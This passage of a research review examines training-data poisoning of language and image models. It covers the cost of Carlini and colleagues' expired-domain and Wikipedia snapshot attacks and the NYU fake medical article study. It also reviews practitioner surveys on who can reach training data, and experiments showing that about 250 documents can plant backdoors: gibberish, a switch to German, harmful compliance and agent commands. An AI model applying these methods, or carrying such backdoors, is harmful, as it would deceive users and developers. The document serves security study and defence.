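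Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia read the articles in random order when making a snapshot, or delay each snapshot's release by a day and apply trusted editors' corrections in the meantime. They estimate that the delay would cut vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth of its previous level. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues do not say whether the procedure changed.

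### False medical articles for under $100

Neither attack provides a cost estimate for poisoning ordinary web text, which makes up most of a language model's training data. The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation by Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, describes a simulated attack in which the researchers themselves put false medical information into a popular training dataset.

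According to the news site TechSpot, the dataset was the Pile. The researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile mentions these topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write convincing false articles, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with these articles. Models trained on the altered data gave more false information about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects.

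The researchers then reduced the false articles to 0.001% of the training data, and more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to judge alone, since unpoisoned language models also make medical mistakes. But NYU Langone, the medical centre where the study's lead researcher works, says the risk of medical harm was significantly greater at this level. Five standard medical benchmarks failed to distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, and neither instruction tuning nor careful prompting undid the damage. Checking the models' answers against a database of medical facts did help, catching 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation.

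The price is an extrapolation to a much larger model. TechSpot quotes the researchers as saying that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate. That is consistent with poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or 20 million tokens, if each article has about 500 tokens. But the estimate assumes that the larger model would need the same share of poisoned data as the models in the experiment.

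It also covers only writing the articles. Somebody would still have to publish all 40,000 where crawlers would find them, and enough would have to get past deduplication and filtering. NYU Langone describes how a website could hide fake articles in code that visitors do not see, but says only that a crawl could potentially pick them up. A false article may not need to enter the training data to affect medical tools that look up documents while answering. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, instructions hidden in such documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoning.

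### What the prices leave out

These estimates are often quoted together, but they cover different things. For comparison, the table also includes Shejwalkar and colleagues' figure for the phones needed to attack Gboard.

| Estimate | What it buys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues: $60 a year | Control of about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 75,000 in COYO-700M | Finding the domains and running a server; captions that suit the attack; any say over who downloads the list |
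| Carlini and colleagues: up to $1,000 | Domains for ten attacks on picture labels, six of which worked in simulation | The same labour; users who check hashes; persistence through further training |
| Carlini and colleagues: no price given | One Wikipedia edit with a 6.5% chance of reaching the snapshot | User accounts; blocks by editors; later filtering; any effect on a model |
| Alber and colleagues, quoted by TechSpot: under $100 | The text of 40,000 false medical articles | Publishing them; crawling and filtering; proof that a model as large as Llama 2 70B would learn from them |
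| Shejwalkar and colleagues: $2.5 million | 100,000 phones, or 0.01% of Gboard's installations | Breaking into the software on each phone; avoiding detection by Google |

Of these estimates, the $60 figure covers access and inclusion most completely. Once the attacker owns the domains, anyone who downloads the full list without checking hashes will receive the poisoned pictures, unless a later filter removes them. Labour would probably add little to the cost, because a script can do the work of looking up a great many domains and checking the price of thousands, as Carlini and colleagues had to do. The risk of detection could be a bigger obstacle, because buying a domain leaves payment and registration records, and the pictures stay on a public server where anyone can inspect them.

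The attacker also cannot choose the victim, because they have no way to make a particular company download the poisoned list. That may suit a vandal, or someone content to affect any model. For an attacker targeting a specific company, the cost per success could be far higher than $60, and these estimates don't show how much higher.

One of the sceptics' questions can be answered from the price of generating text. Alber and colleagues' figure works out at about $5 per million tokens. At that rate, the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would cost about $2. Even 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset, the share that Hu and colleagues assume, would cost about $75,000 to write. A company or a government could easily afford that, but would still have to get the text into the dataset.

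### Who is exposed, and whether the fix works

The domain attack affects only people who download pictures from a published list of addresses after the attacker has bought the domains. Developers are safe from it if they saved a copy of the pictures earlier, or if they run their own crawler and never use such a list. We can therefore conclude little about the largest commercial models from the $60 figure. OpenAI does not name the image-text datasets behind GPT-5.5, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them began as a list of addresses.

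The 800 downloads are the best reply to this objection because they show that people were still fetching pictures from these lists years after publication. This establishes a risk to researchers, smaller developers and anyone who builds on the models they release, but not to a laboratory with its own crawler.

The committee that accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, raised a different complaint. It noted that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so in its view the paper had not exposed a fundamental flaw in any established defence. Carlini and colleagues agreed about the condition, but replied that it held for "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". They compared the attack to well-known software exploits that still work because programmers do not always use the known protections.

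Carlini and colleagues have the better argument on practicality. An attack is still realistic if a defence exists but few people use it. After the team contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

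One reason is that the check throws away good data. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 version of Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. A user who insisted on exact matches would lose 1.8 million pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of the data, but attackers can craft malicious pictures that still match.

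Hashes also don't protect against a page that was malicious from the start. If the maintainer's crawler collected a false medical article, a hash only confirms that the user received the same false article. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare with and no editor to catch bad changes. Fixing the image lists would therefore leave the main source of text for language models as vulnerable as before.

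NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with government agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, warns organisations not to assume that web-scale datasets are free of malicious content, and recommends hashes to detect tampering. CADE's summary, *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, says that the guidance covers both split-view and frontrunning poisoning and repeats the $60 price.

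The price is based on domains that had expired by August 2022 and registrar prices from July 2023, and the list of datasets with hashes dates from the 2024 revision. In the original survey, older datasets had more expired domains, so an attacker in 2026 could probably buy a larger share of LAION-400M than the table shows. Only a new measurement would show whether as many people still download the dataset and how many of them check the hashes.

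Some later accounts also describe the attacks as having happened, although Carlini and colleagues did not poison Wikipedia or the LAION data that others download. A memorandum by INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning. Carlini and colleagues served only error messages from the domains they bought, and planted pictures only in their own copy of LAION-400M.

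## The case that exposure depends on the organisation

An attacker who buys expired domains does no harm to a company that has never downloaded a public list of image addresses. A company that trains on its customers' messages may have more to fear from those customers than from strangers on the web. Differences like these give reason to doubt that one ranking of poisoning attacks could fit every organisation.

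The evidence comes mostly from surveys of people who build machine-learning systems at ordinary companies. Poisoning ranks high among the attacks they fear, but few have seen it happen, and most say outsiders cannot access their training data.

### The attack companies fear most

The earliest of these studies came from Microsoft. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, speaking at each to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security. They went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning. Six chose model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and four chose backdoors, which the list treated separately. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation had only one vote.)

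The question was about damage, so the answers are weak evidence of likelihood. A company can rank poisoning first because the result would be terrible, even if no outsider could carry it out. The researchers suspect that the vote also reflects the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting abuse in 2016. A financial technology firm mentioned Tay when it explained its fear of inappropriate product recommendations.

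Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and one security analyst called such attacks "futuristic" compared with fraudulent emails and malware. The sample also leaned towards security specialists, since ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, and it included no startups.

### What practitioners have seen

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes. They were then asked for a short description, and most of the descriptions were about something other than circumvention.

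| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Evasion (inputs that make a finished model go wrong) | 3 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

In the sample, 1.4% reported poisoning. Even if all nine unclear answers referred to poisoning attacks, the figure would be only 8%. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. They already had access to the data and needed no technical skill, which makes them very different from the attacker in most research papers.

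The same survey gave participants a two-sentence description of poisoning, without naming it, and asked how relevant it was to them and why. The most common reason for calling it irrelevant, given 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the data. Participants also cited the way their organisation used its model (nine times) and doubt that anyone would bother (eight times). One participant, whose company trained on data from its own clinical studies, thought interference very unlikely.

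Participants who found poisoning relevant also cited their own circumstances. One, who used AI for security, thought tampering with the training data was one of the best ways for an attacker to get past the system. Another pointed out that many users shared the data. Participants at IT security companies rated backdoors significantly more relevant than other participants did. Grosse and colleagues conclude that a threat model should always account for the particular system and how the organisation deploys it.

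These answers support the view that exposure depends on the organisation, but they are opinions about risk. To see how easily people express concern, the researchers included an invented attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Participants rated it well below the real attacks, though some still reported high concern.

### Who can reach the training data

A year later, Grosse and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, asked about access instead. They surveyed 271 practitioners between 21 April and 6 July 2023. They recruited unpaid participants through social media, LinkedIn and online communities for AI workers, looking for people who worked directly with models or data. About a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees and 28% at companies with more than 1,000. Just over half had models in production.

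The main results on training data were:

- 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% (18 people) said that it was public.
- 4.7% met the full conditions for a backdoor attack. The attacker must be able to reach the training data and later send the model an input containing the trigger.
- 48.1% took a model trained by someone else and fine-tuned it. Only 24.3% used no outside models at all.

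Because so many companies build on someone else's model, a company with closed data may still inherit a problem from its supplier.

Grosse and colleagues then compared the share of training data that their participants took from public sources with the share altered by attacks in research papers. For the latter, they relied mainly on Cinà and colleagues' survey of image attacks.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this share | Backdoor papers that alter this share | Participants who take this share from public sources |
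|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | at most 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | at most 10.7% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| No answer | – | – | 20.7% |

Most participants either used no public data or used a lot of it. Research papers focused on attackers who alter 10–30% of the data, the least common range in practice.

The comparison favours the papers, because the public share in the table is the most an outsider could alter. In most cases an attacker's real share would be far smaller. For example, a company might take 80% of its data from thousands of websites, of which an attacker might control two.

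### Why the threat models are both valid and too generous

Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six of the attacks they studied apply in practice, but also that researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favour.

The first conclusion is about whether the conditions for an attack ever occur. They do, since some participants had public training data and some accepted inputs from anyone. If even a small portion of companies match a paper's assumptions, those companies need a defence. The second conclusion is about how often the conditions occur and how much access the attacker gets. A paper that assumes the attacker controls 20% of the data may describe an attack that is possible but that hardly any company would ever face.

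The number of organisations exposed to an attack depends on how much of the training data it must poison. By Grosse and colleagues' count, an attack that needs 5% of the data could affect at most 40.6% of the participants' models. An attack that needs only a trace could affect anyone who uses public data, which is at most 49% of the sample after subtracting those who used none and those who did not answer. Grosse and colleagues therefore want more research on attacks that alter less than 10% of the data. Carlini and colleagues' domain attack needs 0.01% or less, far below that threshold.

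So this survey is evidence against attacks that need to control a large share of the training data, but only weak evidence against those that need a small share. Some participants whose data was closed to outsiders had collected it from places where outsiders can write, so the 71.6% should not be read as the share of companies that are safe from poisoning. Grosse and colleagues found that 47.1% of the participants with inaccessible data used nothing from public sources, but about 42% took at least 1% of their data from such sources, and 17% took more than half.

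### Problems with the access figures

The question about access had three possible answers: training data was accessible to third parties, under access control, or not accessible at all. These options did not distinguish read access from write access, so a company that publishes its dataset for download would have to answer "accessible" even if nobody outside could change it. The 6.6% may therefore include companies that no outsider could poison directly.

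It is also unclear whom the 71.6% includes. The questionnaire offered three answers, but the paper gives figures for only two. Those figures leave 21.8% of participants unaccounted for, which is close to the share who skipped the question about public sources, so the 71.6% probably combines "under access control" with "not accessible at all". The breakdown of public sources supports this reading, because its percentages fit a group of 121 people, while 71.6% of the sample is 194. If so, roughly 73 participants had data that some third parties, such as a supplier or a labelling firm, could reach with permission. The saboteurs in the earlier survey had the same kind of access.

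Seventy of the 271 participants completed only part of the questionnaire, and the percentages count them in the total. If the missing 21.8% gave no answer about access, 8.4% of those who did answer had public training data. The question about public sources, at least as the paper prints it, also had no option between 15% and 25%, so people in that range had to pick a neighbouring option, say they did not know, or skip the question. This could make the 10–30% range look somewhat rarer than it is.

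These limitations do not overturn the main finding, because the gap between research and practice is large, but they make the small percentages less reliable. The 4.7% who met the backdoor conditions are about 13 people. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of around 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and theirs consisted of volunteers from professional networks, who may care more about security than their colleagues do. In the survey of 139 practitioners, nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire, saying that they knew too little or that the topic was not relevant to their work.

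### Why practitioners may misjudge their exposure

Someone who works on a data pipeline can usually say where the data comes from, but would find it much harder to tell whether anyone has tampered with it. A company that truthfully reports never having seen an attack could therefore still have deployed a model with a backdoor.

The researchers tried to measure this problem by asking the 271 participants how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread evenly around 50, as one would expect if people were guessing, and the researchers dropped the question as uninformative.

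Some practitioners also assume that security is somebody else's job. Many of the analysts Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected popular machine-learning software to be secure against manipulation because large companies had released it. One organisation that rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Grosse and colleagues cite "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy" (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) on why companies deploy so few defences.

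In the 2022 survey, only 28.7% of participants said they knew about attacks on machine learning. They rated the attacks as more relevant than the other participants did, but were not significantly more likely to have experienced a circumvention. They may have understood a danger that others had missed, or they may have absorbed the assumptions of a research literature that exaggerates the attacker's powers. The survey does not show which explanation is correct.

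Practitioners' answers about access are more trustworthy than their answers about attacks, because they can check access. Among the 271 practitioners, knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to how open the data or the model was. But Grosse and colleagues caution that their figures cover only the channels practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be higher.

Only 37% of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deploying them, according to World Economic Forum figures from 2025 in *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

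### Recent surveys that report many attacks

Companies that sell security products have published much higher numbers. IO, which sells software for managing security compliance, announced in September 2025 that 26% of organisations had suffered AI data poisoning within a year (IO, 2025). The figure comes from *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), which is based on a poll of 3,001 people who work in information security in Britain and the United States.

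Respondents reported which types of security incident their business had experienced in the last 12 months, but the question as printed in the report does not define any of the types. In the text, Muncaster describes poisoning as a more advanced attack on companies' home-grown language-model systems, which can sabotage a model or create a backdoor. But a respondent who saw only the words "AI data poisoning" might have ticked the box because a chatbot gave bad answers or a database contained errors. Another question in the same poll lists data poisoning among "AI-driven threats", alongside deepfakes and AI-written phishing messages, although poisoning is an attack on an AI system and the attacker does not need AI to carry it out.

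The other results make the 26% harder to believe. More respondents reported poisoning than ransomware (19%) or social engineering (21%), and almost as many reported it as reported phishing (30%). Ransomware victims know they have been attacked because their files are locked and someone is demanding money. Poisoning is much harder to detect, and it requires a victim that trains or fine-tunes a model. In the same poll, 71% said their business had been fined over data protection in the past year, and 30% put the fines above £250,000. That would mean about 900 respondents worked at companies fined that much, which suggests that many people answered carelessly or misunderstood the questions.

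In the 2022 survey, 17.3% reported a circumvention, but only 1.4% described poisoning. IO's figure might also fall if someone asked for details, though perhaps not as far, because its question was more specific. Respondents only ticked a box, which cannot establish that an attack took place.

HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, uses a broader category, the "AI breach". In its survey of 250 IT leaders, 74% said they definitely knew of one at their organisation in 2024, up from 67% a year earlier. However, the headline of HiddenLayer's announcement for the earlier edition put that year's figure at 77%. The two earlier figures may count different answers, but the choice between them determines whether reported breaches rose or fell. The 2025 edition also found that only 32% of organisations used technology to monitor or defend their AI, and that 16% had tested their models by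 attacking them. It is unclear how so many organisations without these measures could be certain of a breach.

"AI breach" could cover stolen training data, a manipulated chatbot or a malicious model file, so the 74% doesn't measure how common poisoning is. The next year, HiddenLayer (2026) also used the category, reporting that autonomous agents accounted for more than one in eight AI breaches.

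A survey question is more useful when it specifies the method of attack. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, and 32% reported prompt-based attacks on their AI applications in the past year. That figure is easier to accept because anyone who can type into a chatbot can try such an attack. If IO's figure were also correct, poisoning would be nearly as common as an attack that takes seconds and needs no access to training data.

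Many organisations might not be able to give a meaningful answer. Alsop (2026) reports in *A third of European organisations don't know if they've been hit* that 35% of European organisations in a poll by ISACA, an association for IT professionals, could not say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit them. The poll covered attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI, but a company that cannot recognise an AI-powered attack is unlikely to be better at spotting a few altered training examples.

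Reported attack rates can therefore be too high because definitions are loose, or too low because attacks go undetected. This makes them a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on defences.

### What the surveys can tell a frontier developer

The companies in these surveys differ from the developers of the largest language models in ways that affect the conclusions. More than half of the 271 participants worked with inputs that had between 10 and 1,000 features, such as the columns of a table or the pixels of a tiny picture. Datasets the size of ImageNet were uncommon. Because the surveys were anonymous, a few participants may have worked at a frontier laboratory, but the results don't cover such laboratories separately. The surveys also ended in July 2023, before any of today's leading models existed.

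In the sample of 271, companies with more mature AI projects tended to take less of their training data from public sources. The correlation was weak (−0.24) but statistically significant. Leading language-model developers are an exception, since their projects are very mature and they still train on enormous amounts of public web text. They need trillions of words, so they cannot easily reduce their exposure by relying on their own records, as a smaller company can.

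The literal answer to the access question would also be misleading for such a developer. Anyone can publish a page that its crawler might collect, but the developer could truthfully tick "not accessible at all" because no outsider can open its finished training set. The second condition for a backdoor is easy to meet too, because anyone can send a public chatbot text that contains a trigger.

A frontier developer also can't assume that nobody would bother to poison its data. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* consistently reported that foreign states were actively targeting American AI capabilities. Such targeting includes theft and espionage as well as sabotage, so the reports are not evidence of poisoning. But they do mean that these developers face adversaries with far more money and patience than a podcast distributor or a hospital would expect.

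Assessing exposure organisation by organisation still works for a frontier developer, provided the assessor considers who can write to each data source, not who can open the final file. For web pages, the risk then depends on how much text an attacker needs to plant and how much of it remains in the training data.

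## Does the amount of poison needed grow with the training set?

A larger dataset protects a model from poisoning only if the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. Researchers who poisoned pretraining data before 2025 usually assumed this was the case. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly and colleagues challenged the assumption in October 2025 with their 250-document attack.

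### Gibberish after a trigger

The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

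Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are, so random text scores high. Text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

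The attack failed at every size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250. The table gives the results for 250 documents. The perplexity figures are approximate readings from a chart Anthropic published with the study.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
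| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The 250 documents, at 1,680 tokens each, total 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. That is about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, although the share of poison in its training data was over 20 times the largest model's. If that share mattered most, its backdoor should have been the strongest. With 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes finished with rises between about 355 and 460.

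The point at which the models learned the behaviour fits the same pattern. The 600-million-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether they were trained on half the normal amount of data, the normal amount or double. The two largest model sizes began after about 100 to 125. For those sizes, 100 documents may have been almost enough, and the true minimum could be well below 250.

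### Bigger models and bigger datasets

In the main comparison, larger models were trained on larger datasets, which makes the result harder to interpret because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. Hu and colleagues later showed this by training models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same poison at a rate of 0.1%. Their agent backdoor, triggered by a file path, succeeded on 13% of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 93% in the model with 4 billion.

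So the near-constant number could result from two opposing effects. More clean data might dilute the poison, while a bigger model learns more readily from it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their runs on half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over that fourfold range and in models of up to 2 billion parameters.

This gap matters because developers now train models on many more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The highest ratio in the poisoning experiments was 40. If extra clean data does dilute the poison, a small model trained for a very long time would get the dilution without the faster learning of a bigger model.

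### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn, so the team also tried a backdoor that keeps the model's output sensible. They used Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway checkpoint on data in which a trigger of three Latin words was followed by 300 tokens of German. A successfully poisoned model would switch from English to German after the trigger.

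In one experiment, researchers trained models over 300 steps and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Attacks had similar success rates on models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples, even though the models with a lower share had trained on far more clean text by then.

Attacks needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of samples a model trains on in one step. The team suspects that an attack needs poison to appear in a certain number of separate steps. This would not hinder a web attacker, because a few hundred documents scattered through a huge dataset would almost never share a batch.

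Another test used checkpoints from about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through Pythia's training, and trained each one on entirely poisoned batches. All three switched languages reliably after four batches, so a fourfold difference in the amount of earlier clean training data had no visible effect. But four batches contain about 4,100 samples, many more than 250. Concentrating the poison this way probably wasted much of it, but the figure of 250 still comes from one behaviour under one training setup.

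### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments covered a wider range of dataset sizes and a more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. They mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless ones. Increasing the harmless data a hundredfold made little difference to the attack, and the models still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

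To describe the pattern, the team searched for a simple formula that fitted the results. For Llama it was

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Even a trillion examples would raise the number only to 26. The team warns that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the last figure is mainly an illustration of how slowly this curve rises. Their best formula for the Pythia experiments did not include the size of the dataset at all.

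The test was repeated on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor reached 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The fitted formula for this experiment predicts only 32 to 37, which is another reason to treat these formulas as rough. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, had a bigger effect than dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. So an attacker who knows the dataset's size but not the training settings can't calculate how much poison to plant.

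Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in two small open models. The researchers told the larger one, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction for prompts that did not mention Michael, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained the name.

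Their explanation is that the poisoned data alone cannot show whether German goes with Michael or with lists of numbers. The clean lists rule out the second possibility. A simple statistical model of this process predicts that the fraction L of the behaviour that carries over is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c are constants for how strongly the model resists each explanation. As n_c grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, leaving L = 1/(1 + c/n_p). After that, only the number of poisoned examples matters. With the constants the team chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones, not far from the experiment.

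This offers one reason why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the training set, but Clarke and colleagues did not test whether the same thing happens in pretraining. The German backdoor disappeared when unrelated instruction data replaced all the clean lists. The attack also needed a minimum amount of poison, about 500 examples for Qwen3-8B. Once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. Any realistic attack on pretraining data would be that sparse. The gibberish attack worked anyway, but its documents openly displayed the planted behaviour, unlike the lists of numbers.

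### Clean training afterwards

Once the poison stops, further training on clean data weakens the backdoor. In Pythia this happened slowly. After five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the success rate fell roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly. The rate of decline also depended on how the poison was mixed in, but the experiments compared only three mixtures and did not establish a general rule. Clean training also helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to find by accident. Right after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch to German, but this soon stopped as clean training continued.

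Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. The team also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. This test somewhat favours the defender because the examples trained directly against the planted behaviour. Developers do train against harmful answers, but they would have no reason to train against a command they don't know about or a preference for one car brand.

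Because of this forgetting, a fixed number of poisoned documents may not be enough for much larger training sets. In the 13-billion-parameter runs, the model read about a billion tokens between poisoned documents. If someone spread 250 documents through 15 trillion tokens, the gap would be 60 billion. At some spacing, a model might forget more between documents than it learns from each one, and the attack would then need more poison. The slow decline in Pythia suggests that the gap could grow a good deal before this happens, but nobody seems to have tested gaps anywhere near 60 billion tokens.

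### What the researchers themselves say

Souly and colleagues describe the behaviours they tested as a narrow subset of backdoors and leave open whether more complex ones would need more poisoned data. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. In its article on the study, Anthropic calls the gibberish behaviour low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for harder goals such as planting flaws in code or getting past safety training. An attacker could put the gibberish trigger on a website to make models that read the page useless, but this is much less alarming than a model that leaks data.

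The article also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting a page into the training set, not the number of documents. The experiments skipped this step by placing the poison directly in the data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page got in could make that page longer instead of adding more pages. But a longer page may not work as well as more pages. If its pieces ended up in the same batch, the finding about tightly packed poison suggests that much of the extra text would be wasted.

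### Harder behaviours may need far more

No direct replication with models above 13 billion parameters seems to have appeared by October 2026. Hu and colleagues ran the closest test of a more complex behaviour when they also tried their command-running backdoor with fixed numbers of documents. The table shows their results after all later training, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

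| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

When the trigger was a file path, the attack failed with 250 poisoned documents at all three sizes and with 2,500 at the two sizes tested. With 2,500 documents, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts, which works out to about one attempt in 1,400.

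Because these documents were so short, 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much text as the 250 gibberish documents. The 2,500-document runs are a fairer comparison because they used slightly more poisoned text than the gibberish attack, and they had almost no effect. However, the gibberish attack was tested on models right after pretraining, while these models had also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data. The models could have never learned the rule, or learned it and then lost it.

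The table also doesn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour. Fifty thousand poisoned documents worked far better in the 1.7-billion-parameter model than in the larger one, which had 2.5 times as much clean data. That difference could reflect dilution or chance, because each cell is a single run and results vary widely between runs. At a 0.1% share, with about ten times as many poisoned documents, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, all below the 20.8% in the table.

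The table is still good evidence against using 250 as a general estimate of how many poisoned documents an attack needs. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) declines to assume that success rates carry over from one experiment to another, and the same caution applies to document counts.

### Goals without a trigger

Poisoning can shift a model's opinions by degrees, so there is no threshold number of documents as there is for a backdoor, which either fires or doesn't. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one brand name over another. The more of this text their smallest model (65 million parameters) was trained on, the more often it chose the favoured name: 55.3% of the time without poison, 58.3% with 0.001% of tokens poisoned, 64.8% with 0.01% and 73.9% with 0.1%. The share and the number of poisoned tokens rose together,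 so these figures don't show which one matters. But there is reason to expect the share, at least among pages on the topic, to matter more for this kind of attack than for a backdoor, because the planted text competes with everything else in the training data about the same brands, whereas almost no clean text contains a backdoor's rare trigger.

For availability attacks the share almost certainly matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with a controlled share of random poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law,

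Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it trains. If an attacker plants a fixed number of documents and the dataset keeps growing, ε shrinks towards zero and so does the damage.

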